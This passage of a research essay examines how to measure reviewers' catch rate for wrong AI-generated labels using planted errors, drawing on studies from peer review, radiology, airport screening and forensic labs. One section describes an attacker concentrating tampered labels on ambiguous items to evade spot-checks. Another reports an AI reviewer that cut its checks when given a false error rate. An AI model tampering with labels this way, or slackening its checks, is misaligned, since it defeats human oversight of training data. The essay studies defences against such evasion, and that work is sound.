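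The figure of 71 depends partly on when Litvak stopped making the errors harder. Someone who writes planted errors for human reviewers can also choose how hard to make them, and could get almost any catch rate without meaning to.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, dealt with this by planting 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle numerical error might be a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the main text, a clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Detection generally rose with severity, though the three strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

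Grading planted errors by subtlety shows how quickly the catch rate falls as errors get harder to find, so readers don't have to trust that the author chose the right difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that a "subtle" citation error may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" numerical one, and that the planted mix may not match the errors scientists really make.

The overall catch rate depends heavily on the mix of error types. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the citation errors, such as a paper cited for something it doesn't claim. Its overall rate was 61% because the four error types appeared in about equal numbers. If seven in ten natural errors involved citations and the rest were evenly divided among the other three types, its rate would have been about 36%.

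The same system caught 58% of the citation errors in the machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned that literature better, and that general knowledge of the field was enough to spot more of the errors there. So even a separate catch rate for each type of error may not carry over from one subject to another. Reviewers who reliably reject labels that favour a factually wrong answer about cooking may do much worse on questions about tax law.

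Some researchers deliberately remove the easy errors. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote errors that undermined the main claims of machine-learning papers. The researchers then discarded every error that a fresh copy of the same model found or judged too easy, which left 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The best of five models found 39% of the remaining errors, even with ten guesses per paper.

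That low figure is partly due to the filter. DeepSeek's model, which had written none of the errors, found 39% of Gemini's but only 28% of GPT-5's, which were more heavily filtered, although the two sets may well differ in other ways. OpenAI's contractors were supposed to apply a similar but milder filter to the bugs they planted, so the catch rate of OpenAI's reviewers probably understates the share of ordinary bugs they would find.

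### Four ways to make a seed

| Method | Main cost | Likely effect on the measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a correct label | Confirming one answer per seed | Too high |
| Alter a gold item by rule | Writing the rules, after which seeds are cheap | Usually too high |
| Reuse natural errors that experts have confirmed | Searching through many correct labels for each error | Somewhat too high |
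| Have specialists write hard cases | Skilled work on every seed | Too low |

Swapping labels overestimates the catch rate because most swaps land on clear items. It can also underestimate the rate if the developer doesn't first confirm that the AI's labels were right. Where the AI was wrong, the swap corrects the label, and a reviewer who correctly accepts it counts as having missed an error. If reviewers also see the AI's reasons, someone has to rewrite them to support the swapped label.

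Oleson and colleagues described the second method, "programmatic gold", for crowdsourcing in 2011. A program takes an item with a known answer and alters it to reproduce a mistake that workers often make. This gives the organiser a large supply of gold items and exact knowledge of which mistake each one tests for. For preference labels, a rule might swap the label only on pairs where the worse answer is longer, since AI raters tend to favour longer answers. That should be more realistic than swapping at random. But a rule makes isolated and rather uniform changes, and Mahmud's results suggest that these are easier to catch than an AI's own mistakes.

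Natural errors are the most realistic seeds, but finding them can take a lot of expert time. If 1% of labels are wrong, experts have to read about 4,000 labels to find 40 errors, which would take 133 hours at two minutes each even if they missed nothing. Collections of real errors in scientific papers are small for a similar reason, and Xi and colleagues describe one with 91 errors from 83 papers. A set of natural errors also goes out of date when the developer replaces the labeler with one that makes different mistakes.

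This method is biased because the experts overlook some errors, probably the hardest ones. The bias gets worse if the developer saves money by reusing errors that ordinary reviewers caught. In the earlier example, a quarter of those errors would be easy, and the measured catch rate would be 45% when it should be 36%.

Mistakes in the answer key, by contrast, inflate the measured miss rate. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy designs were logically sound and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. The AI reviewers had mostly accepted these six designs, which accounted for half of the recorded misses. Removing them cut the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. A few seeds that aren't really wrong can therefore raise the estimate a lot, especially when reviewers miss few real errors.

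Specialists who write hard cases know what tends to confuse reviewers, so their seeds are probably harder to catch than the average natural error, as the hand-planted software faults seem to have been. Harder seeds make the measured catch rate too low, which is the safer mistake for a claim about detection. But a developer who believes that s is 30% when it is really 60% will pay for twice as many checks as necessary.

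### When the right answer is arguable

A preference label can only be wrong if one of the two answers is better, and on many pairs careful people disagree. Liu and colleagues, who used golden questions to separate careful annotators from careless ones, looked for pairs on which people were unlikely to disagree. They used a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer the first answer, and measured certainty by how far that probability was from one half. The most certain pairs become golden questions, ideally after human experts screen them. Across six preference datasets, one such reward model usually agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of the pairs.

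Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* takes a similar approach with workers' own responses and removes gold items that prove too subjective. If people split almost evenly on a pair, the organiser can't tell whether an annotator who picked the less popular answer thought about it or guessed.

Using the most certain pairs as golden questions works well for finding out who is paying attention but badly for estimating a catch rate, because an AI labeler will usually get those pairs right and make its errors on less certain ones. Liu and colleagues also want golden questions to follow the same distribution as the ordinary items, which a set of the most certain pairs can't fully do.

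Selecting by certainty removes two kinds of close call. One kind is a pair where the answer is arguable. If 60% of careful people prefer the first answer, then about 40% of careful reviewers will accept a mark for the second, and calling that a miss makes little sense. Such a mark also does little harm, since disagreement on pairs like this is part of the usual model of preferences.

In other pairs, one answer is definitely better, but it takes work to tell which. For example, a fluent answer might give the wrong deadline for a tax return, while a clumsy one gives the right deadline. A reward model might give the two similar scores, or score the fluent answer much higher, but an accountant would have no doubt which is better. A spot-check most needs to catch wrong labels on pairs like this, and choosing seeds by the reward model's certainty leaves most of them out.

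The better approach is to let specialists decide which pairs have a definite answer. Several of them could judge each pair independently, using the same written guidelines as the labeler, and the developer could keep the pairs they agree on, whether or not those pairs are easy for a reward model. The catch rate would then be the share of definite errors that reviewers reject.

The error prevalence, p, must use the same definition of an error. Suppose 1% of the labels in a batch are wrong, but half of those are arguable, so only 0.5% are definite errors. If reviewers catch 70% of definite errors, 300 checks have a 65% chance of catching at least one. Using the full 1% in the formula would give 88%.

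### Errors chosen to get past reviewers

Someone who tampers with labels can choose which ones to change. If a tenth of the items in a batch of 100,000 are ambiguous, an attacker who wants 1,000 wrong labels can put them all on ambiguous items. With the catch rates from the earlier example, reviewers would catch 30% of the wrong labels they checked, and a check of 300 items would have a 59% chance of exposing the batch. Estimates from randomly swapped seeds would have been 84% and 92%.

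A catch rate measured with random seeds is therefore an upper estimate of the rate for tampering. Seeds based on natural errors have the same weakness, since a labeler's honest mistakes aren't chosen to fool anyone. It is hard to know how far the true rate falls below the estimate. The attacker may misjudge what reviewers will accept, and the changed labels must also serve the attacker's goal, which may rule out many of the least noticeable changes. Zubeldia and colleagues list the gaming of known weaknesses among the risks of AI reviewers. Human reviewers have weaknesses too, so a developer has some reason to keep the reviewers' catch rates for different types of error confidential.

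One reply is to use the lowest catch rate measured for any type of error, as a developer would when the labeler's errors are unknown. The natural mix of errors then doesn't matter, because any mix of the tested types has an average catch rate at least as high as the lowest one. The lowest of several measured rates also tends to be slightly too low by chance, which makes the estimate more cautious.

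The guarantee covers only the types of error that someone thought to seed, and even within a type the attacker can look for the cases reviewers are most likely to accept. Litvak started with 62 categories, yet the seven errors that no system caught all came from deleting text. A developer who had only inserted mistakes would have had no estimate for omissions, and the lowest measured catch rate would have been too high.

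Developers could extend the list by paying people to search for wrong labels that reviewers accept, and then seeding those. They would need to measure the catch rate on different reviewers, because the first group will have missed some of the errors by chance. If reviewers miss each error half the time at random, a second group will still catch half of the errors that the first group missed. The resulting rate applies only to errors that the searchers could devise in the time they had. An attacker with more time or better knowledge of the reviewers might find a type of error that the reviewers never catch.

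## Does planting errors change the catch rate it is meant to measure?

Planting errors probably does change the catch rate, usually by raising it. Seeding makes wrong labels more common, and people tend to find common things more reliably than rare ones. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of errors during a test than they would without planted errors.

### Why people miss rare things

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the "low-prevalence effect". *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. Participants then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. In most of these newer experiments, the image stays in view until the person answers, as a label does for a reviewer, whereas the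 blips on wartime radar screens were brief.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing here", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

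Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, keeping reviewers interested would help more than telling them to reject when in doubt. Planted errors could raise the catch rate under either explanation.

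### The same cancers, read twice

Experts at work seem to show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work of 14 hospital radiologists. They gave the cases fictitious names. Because they spread the cases over nine months, the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, where the share with cancer was 50%.

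| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in their ordinary work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the cancers were visible to people who looked for them.

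The two readings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. But a false alarm in the test session could not lead to a biopsy, which could have made readers more willing to flag doubtful cases. The sample also had only 50 cancers, so the exact confidence interval for the 30% is wide, from 18% to 45%.

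Errors were common in most of the experiments that have measured how often people reject wrong AI output, so those experiments resemble the test session more than the clinic. If label reviewers behave like these radiologists, their miss rate in ordinary work could be more than twice the rate measured in such a test.

### From one error in a hundred to six

Suppose 1% of an AI's labels are wrong and the organiser plants five known errors for every 100 ordinary labels. Reviewers then see six errors in every 105 labels, a rate of 5.7%, which is almost six times the original rate. Adding five correct labels as controls would lower the rate only to 5.5%.

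Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much planting errors could change the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct labels when 1% of labels are wrong. If planted errors raise the error rate to 5.7%, and the reviewer still considers a miss just as bad relative to a false rejection, the best response is to reject labels more readily. A reviewer who adjusted fully would catch about 89% of errors and wrongly reject about 9% of correct labels. Real reviewers may adjust less, or not at all.

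An organiser who measured a catch rate of 89% with seeds would claim a 93% chance of exposing a 1% error rate with 300 checks, when the chance without seeds is 88%. That mistake is fairly small, but the estimate of remaining errors would be much further off. If reviewers working without seeds found 70 natural errors, a catch rate of 89% would imply that about nine remained, when the true number was 30.

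### Does planting targets help people find the real ones?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants looked for a letter among similar shapes, and the researchers added trials with known targets, called probes. They scored only the "real" trials and compared each person's results with the same person's results in a block without probes.

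| Experiment | What the researchers did | What happened on the real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (102 people) | Added 50 trials with feedback to 250 real ones, either as a single block halfway through or scattered | Detection improved about equally with both arrangements |
| 2 (160 people) | Used two rare targets, T and O, and varied how many of the 50 probes contained each | The more often a target appeared in probes, the more its detection improved |
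| 3 (32 people) | Put one target in 80% of probes and the other in 20%, and tracked eye movements | Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% |
| 4 (81 people) | Used the same 80/20 split, with feedback on the probes for only half the participants | Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% |

The benefit did not carry over to targets unlike the probes. When every probe in the second experiment contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. In the fourth experiment, the probes raised the share of trials containing the favoured target from 10% to 27.5%, and its detection rate rose by 8.4 points. The other target's share rose only from 10% to 12.5%, and the 3-point rise in its detection rate could easily be due to chance.

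The eye movements suggest a reason. With probes, people looked at about as many items as before when no target was present, but began with those that resembled the favoured target. When there was a target, they never looked at it on 12.5% of trials, compared with 17.8% without probes. They were no more likely to recognise a target once they had looked at it.

Feedback was not essential. Half the participants in the fourth experiment received no feedback, so their probes were indistinguishable from real trials, as silent seeds should be. They still got better at finding the favoured target, though not the other one. Participants with feedback were more accurate overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but these averages include the block without probes, in which nobody received feedback. Either the feedback had a lasting effect or the group that received it was better to begin with.

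So even silent seeds could raise the catch rate, and could raise it more for the kinds of error that are planted than for other kinds. Suppose most seeds are labels that wrongly favour the longer answer. Reviewers might learn to look out for length and catch more of these errors, both planted and natural, while still missing labels that favour a confident but false answer.

Reading two answers is very different from looking for a T among Ls. Text has no straight lines or curves to guide the eye, but a reviewer can read with a particular kind of mistake in mind. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied probes from a broad category, such as weapons, would help people find everything in that category.

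### Feedback on misses

Seeding increases the number of errors reviewers meet, and telling them which seeds they missed can also change how they judge labels. The effect of this feedback depends on which items it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A seeding programme can give feedback only on items with known answers. If those are all seeds, reviewers hear only about errors, which should make them more willing to reject labels. Feedback on correctly labelled controls would partly offset this.

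*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) studied a task closer to labelling. On a phone app, 803 people, many of them medical students, marked photographs of skin lesions as cancer or harmless moles, in blocks of 80. Either 20% or 50% of the photographs showed cancer, and participants got feedback after every answer in some blocks and none in others.

With feedback, people were more reluctant to answer "cancer" in the blocks where it was rarer. Without feedback, prevalence made no reliable difference. A block with feedback also shifted people's readiness to answer "cancer" in the next block, while a block without feedback did not. Wolfe found no sign that the shift faded over hours or days. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which the effect of a burst of frequent targets wore off within a few dozen trials, so it is hard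 to say how long a change would last in label review.

When people classify single items without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, people sorted dots into blue and not blue, and as blue dots became rarer, they began to count more of the purplish ones as blue. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) followed up that experiment and found that the usual low-prevalence effect returned when people received feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also reports a strong low-prevalence effect with feedback, in a task where people had to recognise abnormal blood cells.

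Reviewing a label involves looking for flaws in an answer and judging whether they make it worse. Silent seeding might therefore raise the catch rate for errors that are hard to find, such as a wrong date deep in a long answer, but leave it unchanged or lower it for close calls. None of these studies tested preference labels, so the size and direction of the effect there are guesses.

### Knowing that a test is under way

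People may also work differently because they know someone is checking. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording participants improved their overall detection but did not shrink the low-prevalence effect. Being watched and seeing more targets therefore seem to affect detection separately, and a seeding programme that reviewers know about could have both effects. Knowing about a study does not guarantee good results, though, since the radiologists had all agreed to take part in one and still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

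Chen and Howe added images that always contained a target, told participants that these were there to make targets more common, and gave feedback on them. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, where people looked for fuzzy discs that imitated tumours, participants probably found more of the targets in the ordinary images, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The comparison group also differed in having two people read each image, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more frequent targets, feedback and knowing about the added images.

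It does show that planted targets can make people more likely to report a target without making them better at telling targets from non-targets. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, false alarms stayed below about 2%, presumably because an L is hard to mistake for a T after a proper look. Many preference labels are less clear-cut, more like the fuzzy discs. If seeding raised the false rejection rate from 2% to 9%, a check of 300 mostly correct labels would produce about 27 false rejections to adjudicate instead of six.

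### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Reviewers who know about the seeds may ask how many there are. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how a stated error rate affects checking, although the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs written by another model, each with nine figures, and could look up the source of any figure. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

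In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer looked up all nine figures every time and caught every error. When told the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and in 29 of 40 briefs it made none. It let a wrong figure through in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). Since 12 briefs contained an error, the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%.

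The model checked less when given the false rate, but it judged what it saw just as well. Whenever it looked up a source that exposed an error, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 briefs, the model noted that the 3% rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

When given truthful error rates, the model tended to check either everything or nothing. It switched from nothing to everything at an error rate of around 4.5%, where nine lookups cost as much as the errors they were expected to prevent. Seeding that raised the error rate from 1% to about 6% would cross that point, so a reviewer that checks almost nothing in ordinary work could have a high catch rate in the test.

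Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, and the model was following arithmetic that its instructions had set up. Still, Wolfe cites studies in which prior instructions changed how readily human observers reported a target, so a stated rate could plausibly matter to people too. Reviewers who are told that 5% of labels are planted errors also learn that at least one label in 20 is wrong, and a later announcement that seeding has stopped signals that they can relax. It seems safer to tell them that seeds may appear at any time, without giving a rate or an end date.

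### Measuring review or improving it

A catch rate measured under continuous seeding applies to review while the seeding continues. That is no problem for a developer who intends to keep planting errors, because reviewers should also catch more of the natural errors that resemble the seeds. But if a developer seeds for one week and then stops, the error rate drops back from about 6% to 1%, and the measured catch rate is a poor guide to the weeks that follow. Some of the improvement may last if reviewers had feedback during the test, but Wolfe followed people for only six days.

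Seeds must be rare to measure ordinary review without disturbing it. One seed per 500 labels would raise the error rate only from 1% to about 1.2%, but reviewers would have to review 20,000 labels to see 40 seeds. At two minutes a label, that would take 667 hours, compared with 27 hours at one seed per 20 labels. A small team would wait a long time for an answer, but a large operation might do that much reviewing anyway, and Evans and colleagues suggest their own slow method as a routine audit for hospitals.

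A developer who mainly wants better reviewing should do almost the reverse.

| | To measure ordinary review | To improve review |
|---|---|---|
| How many seeds | Few, spread over months | Many, for as long as the improvement is needed |
| Which errors | The same mix as the natural ones | Those that matter most or that reviewers often miss |
| Feedback | None until the measurement is over | Immediately after each miss |

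The second approach may also work outside the laboratory. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that projected fictitious threats into baggage X-rays detected more threats than airports that did not. But the same seeded errors can't be used both to train reviewers and to measure their catch rate well, because after months of feedback on one kind of error, reviewers' scores on it reflect how well they learned that kind of error.

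A developer who wants to use planted errors both to train reviewers and to measure their catch rate could hold back a few types of error, planting them rarely and never giving feedback on them. If the catch rate rises from 50% to 80% for the errors reviewers have practised on but stays at 50% for the ones held back, the practice has worked, but the developer should still use 50% in any guarantee about unfamiliar errors.

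## Do reviewers learn to recognise the planted items?

Reviewers probably recognise some planted errors as tests, and each one they recognise can inflate the measured catch rate. A reviewer who suspects a test may reject a wrong label that they would have accepted in ordinary work. If reviewers recognise 40% of the planted errors and reject all of those, then catch 75% of the rest, the measured catch rate will be 85%.

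Laboratories and clinics also use hidden tests, and some have measured how many their staff recognised. The share ranges from none to more than four in ten.

### What gives a test away

A reviewer can recognise a seed without any intention of cheating.

| Route to recognition | Example in label review |
|---|---|
| Repetition | A pair about boiling eggs comes up again three weeks after its first appearance |
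| Visible artefacts | The AI's own explanations use American spelling, but the rewritten ones on seeds use British spelling |
| Uncharacteristic errors | A label favours an answer that puts Paris in Spain, when the labeler's usual mistakes are subtle |
| Regular spacing | Every twentieth label is wrong |
| Feedback | A message after each missed seed shows the reviewer what a test looks like |
| Comparing notes | Two reviewers discover over lunch that they have both judged the same pair |

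Repetition is hard to avoid when good seeds are difficult to produce. At two minutes a label, a reviewer gets through about 240 labels in an eight-hour day, and 12 of those are seeds if the organiser plants one in every 20. A pool of 40 seeds would run out on the fourth day. From then on, every seed would be a pair the reviewer had already seen, while ordinary pairs from a batch of 100,000 would hardly ever repeat. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that crowd workers flag gold questions when the pool is so small that the questions repeat.

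Reviewers can also recognise a planted item by its difficulty. The golden questions that Liu and colleagues planted had unusually clear answers, and their payment scheme gives annotators a bonus for doing well enough on those questions. An annotator who noticed that some questions were unusually easy would have a financial reason to look out for more of them.

### Workers who pool what they have seen

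Gold questions in online labelling jobs come from a pool much smaller than the job, so each one turns up more often than an ordinary question. Checco, Bates and Demartini pointed out in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that workers could exploit this by sharing information about the questions they had seen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), the same researchers estimated how well this would work.

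In one model of a job with 5% gold questions, the chance of identifying a gold question is above 99.9% once 50 workers have taken part, even if each has answered only ten questions. The chance falls steeply when the pool of gold questions is larger and fewer people do the work. If each worker answers 30 questions and more than 16% of the questions are gold, the chance is still below 20% when a quarter of the job is done.

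Checco and colleagues then replayed the records of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. In the simulation, every worker shared information, answered the suspected gold questions as well as before, and ignored the rest. In some versions of the first job, they finished in a fifth of the original time. In the second, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, they finished in about half the original time and their accuracy fell by about 4%. Average accuracy stayed above the 70% workers needed to keep the job, so the usual quality control would not have flagged the typical worker.

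The simulation assumed that every worker took part. If only a tenth did, the time saved would be negligible. A larger pool also helps, but the researchers estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of the job. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference.

Real workers used the information more responsibly than the simulated ones. In one experiment, 244 people read product reviews and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Some participants had a tool that marked every gold question. They spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, and average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Another group had a tool that marked some gold questions only faintly and missed others, and they worked much like people with no tool.

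Checco and colleagues suggest that workers may have found the job less stressful when they knew where the tests were. But participants also knew that the organiser had supplied the tool, which may have discouraged them from using it to cut corners.

Hettiachchi and colleagues made the tests visible on purpose. Their workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs, with up to 14 faces in each. The researchers tried extra pay for crowded photographs, bonuses, splitting up the task, and having workers improve one another's boxes. None of these improved the results, but "visible gold", which gave workers regular feedback on their accuracy, did. The best version, which adjusted the testing during the job and gave warnings and bonuses based on the results, raised accuracy by about 7% over the same job without visible gold.

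Open tests may therefore be good for the work, but seeded errors have a weakness that ordinary gold questions don't. Workers who spot a gold question still have to work out the answer, so a high score at least shows that they can do the task. Rejecting a seeded error is always right, so a reviewer who recognises one can score a catch without reading either answer. Clean controls remove this shortcut if they look just like the seeds, because a reviewer who spots a test still has to work out whether the label is wrong.

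### Fictional guns in real luggage

Threat image projection, which many countries require at airports, tests baggage screeners while they work. The software merges a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. It chooses a position and angle for the threat and has to match its colour and sharpness to the rest of the image. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test.

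The projected threats make targets less rare and provide feedback that screeners would otherwise hardly ever get. Airports also use the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener reports, to judge individuals. Under European Union rules, screeners whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. Screeners therefore have good reason to care about the score, and the feedback regularly shows them what projected threats look like.

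The ethnographer Chiara Bassetti reported in 2017 that screeners recognised some projected images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, set out to measure how common such images were. They first interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed threats in odd positions or at odd angles. Four mentioned threats in places where no terrorist would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed a sound or a delay that revealed the test.

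In the main study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from the airport where they worked, with at least 12 people rating each image.

| What the screeners saw | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic position or angle | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| At least one of the two | 34% | 8% | 65% |

The screeners said that only 14% of the images looked artificial in general. They were asked about this first, before more specific questions drew their attention to particular faults.

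These percentages don't measure how many tests screeners recognise at work. The raters had spent an hour learning about artefacts, knew that every image contained a projected threat, and had no reason to hurry. At a busy checkpoint they would probably notice fewer artefacts. But they might recognise some tests by signs they can't name, which a rating exercise would miss.

The hit rate at this airport was 88%. If screeners had recognised and reported every image with a fault (34% of the total), their hit rate on the rest would have been about 82%, and their miss rate 18% instead of 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the official figure probably overstates how often screeners would find real threats, because the unrealistic images should generally be easier to spot. They still consider the figure useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher hit rates also do better in a certification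 test.

That comparison supports the ranking of screeners but not the figure of 88%, because screeners know when they are taking a certification test. Covert tests, in which someone carries a dummy weapon through the checkpoint, would be a better guide to the true level, although they test the whole checkpoint and not just the screener.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also suggest that screeners may start searching for artefacts instead of weapons. Similarly, a label reviewer might scan the AI's explanation for signs of editing and pay less attention to which answer is better. That reviewer could then catch more of the seeded errors but fewer of the natural ones.

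### Recognised tests in laboratories and clinics

At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the quality staff invent criminal cases and slip them into the ordinary workload, with fictitious suspects and real drugs, blood samples or bullets. By 2018, they aimed to make these cases about 5% of each section's work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how the staff also encouraged analysts to report any case they suspected was planted. Analysts had to give a reason for each guess, and they received a gift card if they were right or paid $1 if they were wrong.

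From 2015 to 2018, analysts recognised 51 of the 861 hidden tests they completed, or 5.9%. (The published total of 901 includes 40 firearms checks in which the examiners knew about the exercise.)

| Section | Tests completed | Tests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
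| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Small details often gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing more messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood samples in the same batch had consecutive case numbers. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples gave almost identical results. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

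The analysts completed every test satisfactorily, so the Houston results can't show whether recognising a test improves performance. Hundl and colleagues do cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary work than on declared tests.

Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (Kahan, Liu and colleagues, 2004), people trained to play patients visited 56 trainee family doctors. They posed as patients with high blood pressure or insomnia whose underlying cause was drinking. The doctors recognised that the patient was simulated on 45 of 104 visits (43%), usually because the patient "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than most people at the clinic.

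Doctors scored substantially higher on the visits where they recognised the simulated patient. This was also true when Kahan and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor, so better doctors being better at spotting fakes can't fully explain the difference. But a doctor who asks more questions about drinking has more chances to notice an unconvincing answer, so some of the more thorough questioning may have led to recognition instead of resulting from it.

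Other medical studies report much lower rates. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found three reports that gave a figure, and it was only 3%. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, recorded a rate of zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion. The doctors may have had suspicions they did not voice, so zero is better read as a minimum.

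None of these studies involved people who review AI labels. Liu and colleagues' experiment with preference pairs came closest, but it did not measure how many golden questions people recognised. Any recognition rate for label reviewers is therefore an inference from other work.

Label reviewers could recognise planted items more or less often than the people in these studies did. Recognition may be harder because a seeded label has no handwriting or packaging to reveal it, and nobody has to play a role. But a full-time reviewer might see 12 seeds a day, while each of Kahan and colleagues' doctors saw only two simulated patients in the whole study. Comparing notes could also reveal more than it does in crowdsourcing, where several workers normally answer each ordinary question. If a spot-check gives each ordinary labelled item to only one reviewer, any labelled item that two reviewers have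 both seen must be a test.

### Correcting the catch rate for recognised seeds

Suppose reviewers recognise a share d of the seeds and always reject those, and catch the rest at their ordinary rate, s. The observed catch rate is then d + (1 − d)s, so s = (observed rate − d)/(1 − d).

The same correction is simpler in terms of misses. Reviewers miss only seeds they don't recognise, so the true miss rate is the observed miss rate divided by 1 − d, where d is the share of seeds they recognise. If reviewers recognise 40% of seeds and miss 15% of all seeds, their true miss rate is 15/60, or 25%.

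The table applies the correction to an observed catch rate of 85%. The last column again assumes that 1% of labels are wrong and that reviewers check 300 labels.

| Share of seeds recognised | Corrected catch rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| 6%, as in Houston | 84% | 92% |
| 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 25% | 53% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

The correction is small when reviewers recognise only a few of the seeds, but it grows quickly once they recognise most of them. In the last row, reviewers recognise 85% of the seeds and approve all other labels, much like the simulated crowd workers who ignored everything except the suspected gold questions.

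Recognition can also look like improvement. If reviewers catch 70% of natural errors throughout a project but gradually learn to recognise half the seeds, their measured catch rate rises from 70% to 85%. For the same reason, a reviewer with a year's experience may outscore a newcomer simply by having seen more of the seed pool.

If the organiser knows which seeds reviewers recognised, the easiest correction is to leave those out. Suppose reviewers reject 34 of 40 seeds, including all 16 that they recognised. Without those 16, they caught 18 of 24, or 75%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 90%. Even catching all 24 would rule out only miss rates above 11.7%, compared with 7.2% for catching all 40.

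The formula assumes that reviewers reject every seed they recognise. With well-matched clean controls, they might reject only 95% of recognised seeds, because they would still have to decide whether the label was wrong. For an observed rate of 85% and d = 40%, the corrected rate would then be 78% instead of 75%. The formula's assumption is therefore cautious, because it gives the lower estimate.

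A riskier assumption is that recognised seeds are as easy to catch as the others. Suppose half the seeds are easy, with a natural catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of 50%, for an average of 70%. Reviewers might recognise 80% of the hard seeds and none of the easy ones, perhaps because the specialists who wrote the hard seeds had an unusual style. The observed rate is then 90%, and the formula gives 83%. If reviewers instead recognise 80% of the easy seeds and none of the hard ones, the formula gives 57%. Correcting the rate for each type of seed separately gives the right answer in both cases.

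### Estimating how many seeds reviewers recognise

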